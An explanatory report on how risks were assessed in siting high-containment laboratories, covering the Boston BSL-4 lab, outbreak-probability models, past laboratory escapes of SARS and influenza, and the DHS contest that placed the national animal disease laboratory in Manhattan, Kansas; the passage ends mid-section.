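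The contractors also assumed that control measures would cut the reproduction number immediately. In real outbreaks, the number usually takes weeks to fall. For SARS, this can take 5 to 25 days even in a hospital where staff know there is a problem, and people keep infecting others in the meantime.

By December 2011 the National Research Council committee had read a nearly finished draft of 1,700 pages and called it a "substantial improvement". It found the modelling of spread between people satisfactory, and its remaining doubts were mostly about how often accidents would happen. The committee thought unreported needlesticks might be much more common than the contractors assumed, because workers may fear punishment or stigma. It also considered the estimates for human error and failed respirators too optimistic, and suggested testing a higher frequency for severe earthquakes. It cited a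 figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ in one table as false precision, because experts had guessed so many of the inputs.

### The 2012 assessment, step by step

For the final version, the analysts first chose thirteen pathogens, seven for BSL-3 and six for BSL-4. They picked pathogens that the laboratory expected to study or that worried the public and the courts, and made sure the list covered a range of diseases.

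Next they sorted the 300 or so possible events into 30 groups and picked five kinds to analyse in detail: a needlestick, a leak in a centrifuge (a machine that spins samples at high speed), an earthquake, a transport accident and deliberate acts. They placed most events in broad frequency bands, such as once in 1 to 100 years or once in 100 to 10,000 years. Following federal guidance, they did not analyse events rarer than once in 10 million years.

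The third step was to estimate how many people an accident would infect directly. For the centrifuge, NIH expected a tube to break unnoticed once every 1 to 100 years. One to four BSL-3 workers would breathe in zero to nine units of the pathogen, a unit being one bacterium, one virus particle or a small clump. If their respirators also failed, they might breathe in up to 900 units. The analysts then used dose-response curves, which relate dose to the chance of infection. Human data were scarce, so they relied partly on animal experiments and expert opinion. They estimated that an unnoticed break would infect a worker once every 100 to 10,000 years. For needlesticks, they had no good data on dose and assumed that every exposed worker became infected.

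The analysts then considered secondary infections. According to NIH, four of the thirteen pathogens do not pass between people. The Nipah, Andes, Lassa and Junin viruses seldom do, and the analysts had too little information to model them. They treated Marburg virus as a close match for Ebola. That left plague, Ebola, SARS and 1918 influenza for the full calculation. The table shows NIH's estimates for an infection that begins with an unnoticed, unreported needlestick.

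| Pathogen | At least one secondary infection | Larger outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | About 10 cases: once in 10,000 to 1 million years |
| SARS and Ebola | Similar to plague: one to a few cases possible, but unlikely in 50 years | Unlikely even in 1 million years |
| 1918 influenza | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | More than 100 cases: once in 100 to 10,000 years. More than 1,000: once in 10,000 to 1 million years |

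NIH put an influenza outbreak reaching 1,000 people in a rarer frequency band than one reaching 100, even though an outbreak that had already reached 100 would probably reach 1,000 unless somebody stopped it. The width of the bands may explain part of this, since frequencies as close as once in 9,000 years and once in 11,000 years fall in different bands. The analysts also took account of vaccines, drugs and isolation, which might halt some outbreaks between those two sizes.

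Long waiting times can also make a risk sound smaller than it is. NIH expected the laboratory to operate for 50 years. Over that time, an event that happens on average once in 10,000 years has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring, and one that happens once in 100 years has a chance of about 39 per cent. NIH's range for an influenza outbreak of more than 100 people covers both frequencies. Its conclusions gave a narrower range, in which infections from a release of SARS or 1918 influenza would be expected over 500 to 5,000 years of operation, and called this "far beyond the facility lifetime". That is true of the average wait, but the chance over 50 years is still between 1 and 10 per cent, which is a lot for a virus that might cause a pandemic.

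The last step was to compare the sites. Accidents inside the building would be equally likely anywhere, so the risk to workers was the same at every site. In most of the cases NIH analysed, the risk to the public was slightly lower in Tyngsborough and Peterborough than in Boston. NIH considered the differences minimal because the ranges for the three sites overlapped considerably.

The overlap between the sites' error bars is weaker evidence than it seems that their risks are similar. Much of the uncertainty concerns how often a worker becomes infected, and that frequency is the same at every site. If NIH's estimate of it is ten times too low for Boston, it is ten times too low for Peterborough too. Analysts can therefore know the ratio between two sites' risks fairly well even when they are unsure of both risks, and error bars this wide would overlap even if the difference were fairly large.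 NIH's finding that the sites differ only slightly is still plausible because of how outbreaks grow.

The final assessment kept the frequency bands for unreported needlesticks and severe earthquakes that the committee had questioned. If needlesticks are more common than estimated, the risk is higher at all three sites, but the comparison between them stays the same. NIH then reaffirmed its decision to help pay for the Boston building.

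### From one infected worker to an outbreak

A short calculation shows why moving the laboratory makes a limited difference. Suppose one worker goes home infected and nobody notices. Each infected person infects R others on average, but the number varies, and by luck the first few people may infect nobody. Let *q* be the chance that the whole chain of infections dies out. If the worker infects three people, all three of their chains must die out too, and the chance of that is *q*³. Adding up the possibilities for every number of people the worker might infect gives an equation for *q*.

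The simplest assumption is that everyone is equally infectious and that the number each person infects varies only by chance, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The equation is then:

*q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*))

If R is 2, the solution is *q* = 0.20, so the outbreak takes hold about 80 per cent of the time. If a less crowded site reduces R to 1.8, it takes hold about 73 per cent of the time. If R is 1 or less, the only solution is *q* = 1, and every chain eventually dies out.

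Real infections are less even. In some diseases most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. Epidemiologists describe this with a number called *k*, which is smaller when fewer people do most of the spreading. Using a negative binomial distribution, which allows for this unevenness, the equation becomes:

*q* = (1 + R(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

Pandora Report's *Supporting Information* (2024), a technical appendix on outbreak modelling, cites an estimate of 0.93 for *k* in 1918 influenza. For SARS, it cites a study with estimates from 0.006 to 0.17. The table uses 0.93 for 1918 influenza and 0.16 for SARS.

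| R | Pattern of spread | Chance that the outbreak takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone equally infectious | 80% |
| 1.8 | Everyone equally infectious | 73% |
| 2 | Somewhat uneven (*k* = 0.93) | 49% |
| 2 | Very uneven (*k* = 0.16) | 16% |
| 1.8 | Very uneven (*k* = 0.16) | 14% |
| 1 or less | Any pattern | 0% |

With *k* at 0.16, about two-thirds of infected people infect nobody, so most chains of infection end at once. The few that survive can grow very fast, because they usually include someone who infected many people. The pattern of spread affects the chance of an outbreak far more than a 10 per cent change in R does, but it is also uncertain. For influenza, the appendix used values of *k* from 0.5 to 2, which at R = 2 give a 36 to 62 per cent chance that one infection starts a sustained outbreak.

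The calculation so far overstates the benefit of a remote site because it keeps R at 1.8 indefinitely, whereas the laboratory's surroundings affect only the people infected near it. Suppose that R is 2 everywhere except in the laboratory's small town, where the first worker infects only one person on average. If everyone is equally infectious and the later infections happen elsewhere, the chance that the outbreak takes hold falls from 80 per cent to 55 per cent. Halving the first worker's infections therefore reduces the risk by about a third, which is worthwhile if the remote site has few disadvantages.

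But a remote site does not make the resulting epidemic smaller. If each person infects two others, the tenth round of infections contains about a thousand people, few of whom will ever have been near the laboratory. From then on, the size of the epidemic depends on how people live and travel in the places it has reached, how many are immune, and what governments do. An epidemic that began in Peterborough would spread through Boston, London and Lagos much like one that began on Albany Street.

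### Would a remote site stop the spread?

The best argument for a remote site is that R, the average number of people each case infects, might fall below 1 there. An outbreak would then die out by itself, as long as it stayed in the area. This could well happen with a pathogen that barely spreads in a city. It is much less likely with 1918 influenza, for which estimates from American death records put R between about 2 and 4. To bring R below 1, living in a small town would have to prevent at least half of all infections. The 1918 pandemic gives little reason to expect that, since it killed most of the adults in Brevig Mission, a tiny settlement on the Alaskan coast.

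Even a shrinking outbreak can spread beyond the area around the laboratory. When R is below 1, the average number of people infected, including the first, is 1/(1 − R). That is two people if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9, and any of them might drive to a city while infectious. Tyngsborough is only about 30 miles from Boston. NIH did not study a really isolated laboratory, whose staff would live on site and quarantine before leaving. Such a laboratory would be safer, but as much because of the quarantine as because of the distance.

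The university and its supporters, however, could point to Boston's hospitals. A city hospital may recognise a strange disease sooner and can isolate patients properly. The National Research Council counted the laboratory's link with Boston Medical Center, which has ample isolation space, in the site's favour. But in its first review it had warned that living near a good hospital is not enough. Early symptoms may look like those of any other illness, and poorer residents may not see a doctor in time. The university's tularemia cases, which the patients' doctors missed, support this warning. Hospitals can also spread an infection if staff do not know what they are treating.

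Fast detection is valuable wherever the laboratory is. If each infected person infects two more, three rounds of infection produce fourteen new cases, but a health department that notices after the first round has only two people to find. A rural laboratory could get much of this benefit by testing its staff whenever they had a fever and arranging for a hospital to take them. Boston's advantage therefore depends on how well the university monitors its workers, which it did poorly in 2004.

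Travel weakens the case for both urban and rural sites. Scientists at a rural laboratory still go to conferences, visit their families and change planes at large airports. An infected worker in Boston may expose more strangers on the way home, but one in Peterborough can still reach a crowd within a day. Symptoms often take several days to appear, so an infected worker could board a flight before feeling ill.

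Immunity could change the risk more than location does, because it protects people wherever an outbreak spreads, while a remote site helps only at the beginning. Pandora Report's *Supplemental Information* (2024) argues that people today have partial protection against the 1918 strain, because so many have caught or been vaccinated against the related virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. If, for illustration, immunity blocked 40 per cent of the infections that would otherwise occur, an R of 2 would fall to 1.2, and the chance of an outbreak taking hold would fall from 80 per cent to 31 per cent, assuming all infected people are equally infectious.

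Even for pathogens that do not spread between people, the countryside is not always safer. Mosquitoes spread Rift Valley fever and livestock amplify it, so an escape could be worse in a farming district than in a city. The number of cattle nearby is an important part of the risk at the Kansas site. No single site is therefore safest for every pathogen a laboratory holds. A release of anthrax spores would do more harm in the South End than in the countryside, a cattle virus would do less, and pandemic influenza would perhaps do slightly more.

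### When laboratory workers caught SARS

SARS provides a small test of this reasoning, because the virus infected laboratory workers in three Asian cities soon after the 2003 epidemic ended. In September 2003, Singapore reported that it had infected a graduate student who was studying West Nile virus in a laboratory that also handled SARS. Investigators concluded that SARS had contaminated his samples. In December, a scientist in Taipei became infected after cleaning up a spill in a BSL-4 laboratory. He flew to Singapore for a conference before anyone knew he was infected, but neither he nor the student infected anyone else.

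The third incident, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, spread further. According to the National Research Council, which used it as a model case for NIH's contractors, a worker treated a SARS sample to kill the virus and took it to an ordinary BSL-1 laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked. A graduate student who had watched the procedure fell ill and travelled several hundred miles home by train. When doctors asked whether she worked with SARS, she said no, because her own research was on a different virus. They identified the disease only after her mother, a physician who had cared for her, fell ill and died.

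The World Health Organization counted nine cases in this outbreak, including two laboratory workers. The student infected her mother and a nurse, and the nurse infected five more people. The council also mentions deaths among hospital staff, but the World Health Organization recorded only the mother's death. Health officials traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended.

Across the three cities, four workers caught SARS and no lasting epidemic followed. If everyone were equally infectious and R were 2, the chance that all four escapes would die out would be about 1 in 600. If infectiousness varied widely between people (*k* = 0.16), it would be about 49 per cent. Three of the four workers infected nobody and one nurse infected five people, which also fits the uneven pattern. This is only modest support for the model, because four cases are very few and officials isolated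 patients and traced their contacts, which lowered R by an unknown amount.

These incidents provide no evidence that population density decided the outcome. Singapore, Taipei and Beijing are all large, crowded cities, and the virus spread only in Beijing, within a family and in hospitals where staff did not know patients had it. Two of the four workers travelled long distances around the time they fell ill, one by air and one by rail, so a laboratory in the countryside might not have kept the virus there.

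The size of the Beijing outbreak also matches NIH's forecast that a SARS release would cause a few secondary infections at most. NIH's estimate that this would happen once in hundreds or thousands of years is harder to check. The three incidents in about eight months happened when many laboratories were working with SARS, some of them probably less careful than a new American one would be. Without knowing how many laboratories there were and how many hours they worked, nobody can use the three incidents to calculate a rate for Boston.

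### The influenza of 1977

SARS has been fairly easy to contain because patients are most infectious after they become clearly ill. Influenza spreads earlier, often before anyone has diagnosed it. The closest thing to a test of whether influenza can be contained came in 1977, when an H1N1 virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier started infecting people again. China reported the first known cases that May, and the Soviet Union reported an epidemic in November. Within about a year the virus had spread around the world. Most patients were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses in their youth and were still immune.

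Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. It had therefore spent most of the intervening years without reproducing, and the obvious explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer. Researchers still disagree about how it got out. It may have infected a laboratory worker. Some researchers think it more likely that it came from a vaccine trial in which doctors gave people a virus they had not weakened enough, either as a live vaccine or to test whether a vaccine worked. Virologists who described the early Chinese cases ruled out their own laboratories, saying they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. A few scientists have suggested that it survived naturally in ice, but there is little evidence for this.

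If a single infected worker started the 1977 epidemic, chance played a part, since such a chain of infection often dies out. A failed vaccine trial could have infected many people at once. With R at 2 and *k* at 0.93, ten people infected separately would start a lasting outbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, and a quieter neighbourhood would hardly have changed that. R may have been lower that year because so many adults were immune, but it was evidently high enough to sustain an epidemic.

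The episode shows how little an outbreak's starting point can matter once the virus has spread. Most people who caught the virus lived thousands of miles from any plausible source, and its descendants circulated until the pandemic strain of 2009 replaced them. But since nobody knows where the virus escaped, if it did escape, the episode cannot show whether a more remote site would have prevented the epidemic.

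## How was Manhattan, Kansas chosen for the national animal disease laboratory?

A remote site protects better against foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) than against pandemic influenza, because the FMD virus needs cattle, pigs or similar animals to spread, and a laboratory can be built where there are none. For half a century, federal scientists therefore studied the live virus only on Plum Island, which covers 840 acres and lies a mile and a half off the tip of Long Island, New York. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided to move the work to Manhattan, Kansas, in the middle of cattle country. DHS had picked the town through a contest among communities across the country that bid to host the laboratory.

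### Plum Island and the mainland rule

Foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) is the most infectious animal disease known, according to GAO's *Biological Research* (2009). Nearly every animal exposed to the virus catches it, and the traditional response to an outbreak is to kill infected herds and any others that may have caught the disease. The United States has had no outbreak since 1929. Federal law barred research on the live virus on the mainland unless the secretary of agriculture judged the work necessary and in the public interest, and issued a permit.

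The Plum Island laboratory dated from the 1950s and was wearing out by the 2000s. It also had no BSL-4 rooms. DHS, which took it over from USDA in 2003, wanted a replacement with BSL-4 rooms large enough for cattle, which no American laboratory had. Refurbishing the old building would have cost more than putting up a new one on the island, according to DHS's *Record of Decision for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2009).

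The Farm Bill of 2008 allowed the new laboratory to work with FMD virus on the mainland. It required the secretary of agriculture to issue DHS a permit, subject to the select agent rules (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The permit could cover only one successor to Plum Island. The secretary no longer had to decide whether mainland research was in the public interest, since Congress had already made that decision. By then DHS had been comparing mainland sites for more than two years.

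### How the contest worked

DHS asked for proposals in January 2006 and received 29, mostly from groups of universities, companies and state or local governments. In August it cut the list to 18. That December it told the remaining bidders its strong preferences, which included nearby research programmes, free or nearly free land, and contributions such as roads and utilities. It also wanted local and national farm associations to support the bid, or at least not oppose it.

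One site dropped out, and officials visited the other 17. In July 2007 Jay Cohen, the under secretary who made the decision, chose five finalists: Manhattan; Athens, Georgia; Butner, North Carolina; Flora, Mississippi; and San Antonio, Texas. DHS then added Plum Island, which it owned but had not entered in the contest, because NEPA requires agencies to study reasonable alternatives. The environmental impact statement compared these six sites and the option of building nothing.

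Reviewers from several federal agencies scored each site out of 100 on four criteria. The finalists' scores in the table come from DHS's *Final Selection Memorandum* (2007), and Plum Island's come from an addendum, the *Memorandum for the Record* (2008).

| Site | Research nearby | Workforce | Land, building and running costs | Community acceptance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butner | 96 | 93 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
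| Manhattan | 94 | 83 | 91 | 94 | 91 |
| San Antonio | 87 | 91 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| Athens | 88 | 85 | 97 | 90 | 90 |
| Plum Island | 86 | 83 | 82 | 74 | 83 |
| Flora | 72 | 75 | 93 | 93 | 81 |

The research criterion carried the most weight and the other three carried equal weight, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility Site Selection Process* (2010). The memorandum does not give the exact weights, but weights of 40 per cent for research and 20 per cent for each of the others reproduce the overall scores of all five mainland finalists.

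Reviewers scored community acceptance on four things: endorsements from politicians, businesses, universities and farm groups; money and other practical help; the bidder's plan for engaging the public, including how it would "manage" any opposition; and press coverage. They did not need a poll or a vote of residents. A state government could raise its town's acceptance score by offering money, which also helped the town's score on land and building costs.

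None of the site-selection criteria measured how much harm an escaped virus would do. Reviewers checked sites for wetlands, contamination and access to a large airport, but did not score the number of cattle nearby. A DHS study had counted the livestock in and around the finalists' counties, and the totals ranged from 132,900 in Georgia to 542,507 in Kansas, according to ABC7 New York. DHS argued that the environmental study had found little difference between the sites, so the choice should rest on the original four criteria.

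### What Kansas offered and expected

The Kansas legislature agreed to give DHS 48 acres on the edge of Kansas State University's campus, with room to expand to 70. The land adjoined the university's new Biosecurity Research Institute, which already had BSL-3 rooms for large animals. The state's bid included use of the institute, so scientists could start moving work from Plum Island before the new laboratory was ready. In 2008 the legislature approved up to $105 million in bonds for improvements at the site (SSTI, 2008). The state committed that sum as matching funds, plus $35 million for research, according to *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026).

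In return, Kansas expected about 325 permanent jobs and a $3.5 billion effect on its economy over the laboratory's first 20 years. Chilson took both figures from a 2015 announcement by Kansas State University, which had campaigned for the project. DHS predicted 250 to 350 jobs at whichever site was chosen, with wages of about $27 million to $30 million a year, or roughly $600 million over 20 years at most. The $3.5 billion presumably also includes construction and local spending by workers and suppliers.

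DHS rated Manhattan among the cheapest places to build, but Mississippi's politicians disputed this. Senator Thad Cochran pointed out that DHS had estimated in its own environmental study that building in Flora would cost about $65 million less than building in Manhattan. DHS replied that Kansas's offer of the Biosecurity Research Institute helped offset the difference, and that cost was only one consideration.

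### Support and opposition in the finalist towns

In July 2007, Butner, North Carolina, had the highest scores overall and for community acceptance, but it lost within 18 months, largely because of local opposition. Opponents organised so effectively that some state and federal politicians withdrew their support. INDY Week reported that the campaign also cost the project public money intended for publicity, and that many local officials publicly opposed the laboratory. The state had also offered little money towards the site.

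The reviewers had given Butner 95 for acceptance because its backers had lined up political leaders and run an active publicity campaign, but this was a poor guide to what residents would think once the town was a finalist. A well-organised group also opposed the laboratory in Athens, which had scored 90. DHS did heed early opposition in Columbia, Missouri, where protesters met the visiting officials, and dropped that site partly because growing opposition might prolong the environmental review.

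Plum Island's neighbours in New York and Connecticut were happy to keep the existing laboratory and its jobs, but they had long opposed BSL-4 research there. Their objection ruled out Plum Island, the finalist that was safest for the nation's cattle. Tim Bishop, a New York congressman, proposed that Plum Island keep its existing work, including FMD, and that DHS build only the BSL-4 laboratory elsewhere. DHS rejected the idea because splitting the staff would be inefficient and costly. This was a real drawback, but the compromise would have kept FMD virus off the mainland.

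San Antonio's leaders wanted the laboratory, but the San Antonio Current, a weekly newspaper, called it a "dubious economic and environmental gamble". Flora's backers collected more than 300 letters of support.

In Kansas, DHS found no known public opposition in 2007 and strong support from politicians, businesses and farm groups. A student columnist at Kansas State University later urged DHS to stick with its choice because the state needed the jobs. But when DHS published its draft environmental study in 2008, people commenting on the Kansas site raised concerns about the number of cattle in the region and what a release would cost their owners. Scoles (2022) reported in *The future home of the world's most dangerous pathogens* that residents still had safety questions as the laboratory prepared to open.

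Cattle producers elsewhere had no separate role in the competition. They could speak through the national farm associations whose views DHS had asked bidders to report, or comment on the environmental study like anyone else. About 60 people and organisations wrote to DHS about the final study, and most opposed the choice of Manhattan. Opponents feared, among other things, that a release would ruin ranchers and farmers across the country, and many wanted DHS to upgrade Plum Island instead. DHS replied that it had already answered these points and saw no important new information.

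### Complaints from the losers

The Texas bidders objected to almost every part of the decision. They said that DHS had undervalued San Antonio's research and workforce, miscalculated building costs, neglected the risk of tornadoes and added demands for money late in the process. In September 2008 Texas promised its "best efforts" to find another $56.3 million. DHS refused to consider the offer because the deadline had passed in March, and said Manhattan would have been better value even if Texas had provided the extra money. DHS had told bidders in December 2006 that it wanted contributions, and four of the five finalist groups later told its Office of Inspector General that they had known this by at least midway through the contest. The Texas group sued the federal government in 2009, but the choice of Kansas stood.

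Other complaints concerned political influence. During the contest, Cohen met elected officials representing four of the five finalist groups, although members of his selection committee and a department lawyer had warned him about how the meetings might look. At one of them, in June 2008, Sam Brownback, then a senator for Kansas, urged him to choose Manhattan, according to the Office of Senator Sam Brownback's *Brownback Attends Press Event Applauding NBAF Recommendation Announcement* (2008). Cohen had also made Flora a finalist although his committee had ranked 13 sites above it. He was impressed that Battelle, a company that runs laboratories, had promised to bring in the expertise Flora lacked. DHS later decided that Battelle's promise was not enough.

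The inspector general's staff examined these episodes, found no evidence of bias, and concluded that DHS had run the contest fairly and recorded its reasons. Flora's addition to the list gives this conclusion some support, since Cohen favoured the site against his committee's advice and it did not win. DHS was less careful about appearances at the end. Cohen signed the decision on January 12, 2009, the day the last comment period closed, and DHS published it on January 16. The investigators could not substantiate the suspicion that DHS had ignored the comments.

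### Was the mainland as safe as the island?

In May 2008, the month the Farm Bill became law, Nancy Kingsbury of GAO told a House subcommittee that DHS had not carried out or commissioned any study of whether FMD research could be done safely on the mainland. The Federation of American Scientists reported that DHS had relied on a 2002 USDA study, which covered only whether the move was technically feasible and left out human error. According to CBS News, DHS was already holding forums in the mainland towns to persuade residents that the laboratory would be safe.

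DHS then argued, in the environmental study and a confidential threat assessment, that a release was very unlikely and that its likelihood did not depend on location, because the building and its procedures would be much the same anywhere. It also argued that wherever the virus escaped, the main cost of an outbreak would come from a foreign ban on American livestock products, worth up to $4.2 billion. Bernard Vallat, the head of the World Organisation for Animal Health, which sets the international rules, supported this second point. He wrote that a country loses its FMD-free status as soon as it reports an outbreak, even one on an offshore island, and that the damage depends more on how well officials respond.

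Both points are reasonable, but they leave a gap. The expected loss from a laboratory is roughly:

chance of a release × chance that a release infects animals outside × cost of the resulting outbreak

An island mainly reduces the chance that an escaped virus reaches an animal. Halving that chance would halve the expected loss, even if every outbreak cost the same. Neither DHS's first argument, which concerns the chance of a release, nor Vallat's letter, which concerns the cost of an outbreak that has already begun, addresses this benefit. DHS acknowledged that a release would do slightly less harm on Plum Island, which has water around it and no livestock nearby, but treated the difference as minor.

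In July 2009 GAO concluded that DHS's claim that the mainland would be as safe as Plum Island "is not supported", as quoted in dvm360's *DHS firm on Kansas site for bio-defense research lab*. It criticised DHS's modelling of how the virus would spread through the air, called its economic analysis limited, and found that DHS had not properly described the difference in risk between the island and the mainland. GAO also cited a study that put the economic impact of a release at $31 million on Plum Island and $1 billion in Kansas. The lower figure presumably excludes losses from a national export ban, which would be far more than $31 million, so the comparison probably overstates the island's advantage in any outbreak large enough to stop trade.

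DHS objected that Congress had asked whether the research could be done safely on the mainland, while GAO had asked whether it could be done *as* safely there as on Plum Island. DHS was right about the wording, but GAO's question was more useful for deciding whether to move the research, because the country already had an island laboratory and "safely" has no clear meaning without a comparison.

### Congress withholds the money

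Congress had approved the move in principle through the Farm Bill, but it decided construction funding separately. Its spending law for 2009 barred DHS from committing money to construction until DHS had assessed whether FMD research could be done safely on the mainland and GAO had reviewed the assessment. GAO's report was unfavourable but still met that condition. The House then held back construction money and called for another independent study, according to dvm360.

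Congress next told DHS to carry out a risk assessment specific to the Manhattan site and asked the National Research Council to review it. DHS could not commit construction money until the review was complete. In 2010, the council's committee found that flawed methods might have led DHS to underestimate the risk of an FMD release. Congress ordered a revision and a second review, and froze the construction money again. In June 2012, the committee called the new version "a substantial improvement" but said it still underestimated the risks (The Hagstrom Report, *Risk study on Kansas animal disease research facility still not definitive*, 2012).

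Kansas's governor and senators responded that the last legal requirement had been met and that DHS should start building immediately. They were right about the law, which required DHS to obtain a second review but not a favorable one. Greg Baecher, who chaired the committee, said that nobody yet had an adequate scientific basis for knowing the risks, but that it was up to Congress to decide whether more analysis was needed (Ziegler, *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess*). DHS later took ownership of the land, and work on the laboratory itself began in 2015, five years later than planned.

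The freeze did affect safety, because DHS improved the design between the two assessments, including its resistance to tornadoes. But the reviews could not influence the choice of site, because DHS had chosen Manhattan before carrying out the first assessment devoted to that site. By 2012 federal officials were saying that they would build the laboratory in Manhattan or not at all.

### What did the contest select for?

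Local leaders will usually bid for a laboratory if they expect it to do their area more good than harm. They have little reason to consider losses to ranchers in other states. The organiser of a contest can still find a low-risk site by scoring the wider danger, but DHS treated that danger as nearly equal everywhere and scored the sites on other criteria.

The most important criterion, nearby research on livestock diseases, probably pushed the choice towards places where foot-and-mouth disease could do more harm, because universities tend to study the animals that local farmers keep. Athens had the fewest livestock of the mainland finalists, and the Department of Homeland Security marked it down because its scientists worked mainly on poultry. Kansas had the most livestock and the best match with the laboratory's mission.

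DHS could reply that expertise makes a laboratory safer, because experienced staff should make fewer mistakes and veterinary scientists nearby could recognise an outbreak sooner. Vallat considered early recognition more important than where an outbreak began. DHS also took some account of how well bidders had handled dangerous pathogens, and marked down College Station, Texas, because the university there had failed to report researchers' exposure to select agents. The benefits of expertise might outweigh the risk from the larger number of cattle around Manhattan, but DHS never made that calculation when it compared the sites.

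In practice, DHS chose the site with the greatest scientific and financial benefits among those where opposition had stayed weak. Low perceived risk therefore helped a bidder but was not enough to win. Flora, where support was as strong as in Manhattan, lost because it lacked research. Butner had the strongest research but lost after its residents became alarmed. Kansans' support deserves some weight because many of them depended on cattle and would have been among the first to suffer if a pathogen escaped. But they gave that support in 2007 and 2008, at least two years before DHS produced a detailed estimate of the risk at their site.

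## Why did the estimated risk in Kansas fall from 70 percent to 0.11 percent?

In 2010 a DHS study of the Kansas site implied a nearly 70 percent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape from the laboratory and start an outbreak within 50 years. In March 2012 DHS put the chance of a release at 0.11 percent. Supporters of the laboratory credited changes to its design, according to a local radio station's report, KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). Better design explained part of the drop, but DHS's analysts had also adopted a new method and used optimistic numbers in it. The National Research Council reviewed both studies because Congress had made construction money depend on the reviews, and it thought the second estimate was too low.

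### Where the 70 per cent came from

The Council's 2010 committee calculated the 70 per cent figure from DHS's own numbers, by combining the risks of the separate escape routes and extending them over the laboratory's expected life. It published the result in the last chapter of its National Academies review, *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*. DHS's analysts had estimated the risk of each route only separately. They concluded that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else, but they had not estimated the latter risk, so the comparison had no basis.

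If the chance of an outbreak in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, then:

chance over 50 years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^50

Suppose there are two escape routes, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of causing an outbreak in a given year. Either one alone would be expected to cause an outbreak about once in 83 years. Together they give a risk of about 2.4 per cent a year, or a 70 per cent chance of at least one outbreak over 50 years. The real figures were similar in that most of the risk came from two routes, contaminated objects and workers who breathed in the virus because they wore no respirator and then carried it out in their noses and throats.

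DHS's first plan for the study dealt almost entirely with virus carried away by the wind, according to the National Research Council. The council's committee told DHS to add contaminated objects, liquid waste and solid waste, because the virus had recently escaped from other laboratories in those ways. The analysts then found that wind mattered less than cattle close to the site.

The 2010 committee thought the true risk could be well above 70 percent because DHS had left the hosing of animal pens out of its risk assessment. Cattle are too big for a safety cabinet, so the room itself has to contain the virus. Staff hose down the pens almost every day, which throws virus, dust and dander into the air and clogs the filters.

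### A thousandfold difference

The table compares the two studies. The expected loss is the chance of an outbreak multiplied by its cost.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Average chance per year | 2.4%, or about 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| Likeliest causes | Contaminated objects; workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
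| Cost of an outbreak | $9–50 billion | $16–140 billion |
| Expected loss over 50 years, at the 2010 costs | $6.3–35 billion | About $10–55 million |

The annual risk fell by a factor of about 1,100. The 50-year risk fell by a factor of only about 640, because cumulative probability levels off as it approaches 100 per cent. The 70 per cent figure covers only releases that infect animals outside the laboratory, while the 0.11 per cent figure covers any release, including one that infects nothing, so the gap would be wider if both studies had measured the same thing.

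DHS expected to spend $1.14 billion on the laboratory at the time, according to KCUR's *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012). The expected loss was at least five times that amount using the 2010 figures, but less than 5 per cent of it using the 2012 probability. A member of Congress could reasonably have voted against the laboratory based on the first estimate and for it based on the second, without changing their view of how much risk was acceptable.

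This calculation is crude. It counts one outbreak at most, weighs a loss in 40 years the same as a loss tomorrow, and leaves out the laboratory's benefits from vaccines and from catching a natural outbreak early. It also uses the 2010 costs for both studies. In 2012 DHS raised its cost estimate to $16–140 billion, partly because it modelled larger and longer outbreaks. With those costs the expected loss is about $18–154 million, still far below the 2010 figure.

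### Better plans and stricter rules

Some of the fall in risk was real. *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases* (Pendell, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reported that architects had finished 65 per cent of the design by 2012, and that the planned building could withstand winds of 228 miles an hour, up from 90 in the first version. The 2010 committee had been seriously concerned that DHS meant to save money by leaving out the second set of HEPA filters on the exhaust air. A second committee found that the new plans dealt with the first committee's design concerns, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*, a chapter of the 2012 review. The second committee thought the design looked sound, but it had not been asked to judge the engineering and warned readers not to take its comments as a verdict on the building's safety.

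However, stronger walls cannot explain most of the drop. In the 2010 estimate, the risk came mainly from people and the things they carried, and a tornado-proof room would not stop a worker from leaving with virus in his nose.

DHS had changed its rule on respirators, and the 2012 analysts assumed that everyone working with infected animals would always wear an N95, a close-fitting mask that filters out fine particles. Work without respirators had contributed about half of the 70 percent, and the second committee suspected that DHS had changed the rule for this reason. The committee doubted that respirators were needed. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere did not require them, and experiments after the British epidemic of 2001 had found that, for at least a couple of strains, a shower and a change of clothes stopped staff from carrying the virus between animal rooms.

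That evidence casts doubt on the 2010 estimate as well as the 2012 one. If showers work, DHS initially overestimated the danger from workers' noses, which made its 70 per cent figure too high. But even if the respirator route accounted for half of the estimated annual risk and was actually harmless, removing it would lower the 50-year risk only to about 45 per cent. The rest of the fall, to 0.11 per cent, must have had other causes.

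### How small numbers multiply

Much of the drop came from the inputs to a new calculation. In 2012 the analysts drew event trees, diagrams that follow an accident through each safeguard and branch according to whether the safeguard works or fails. For each part of the building, they estimated how much virus was present and how it might leave, whether in the air, in liquid or solid waste, or on a person or object. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch for 142 events.

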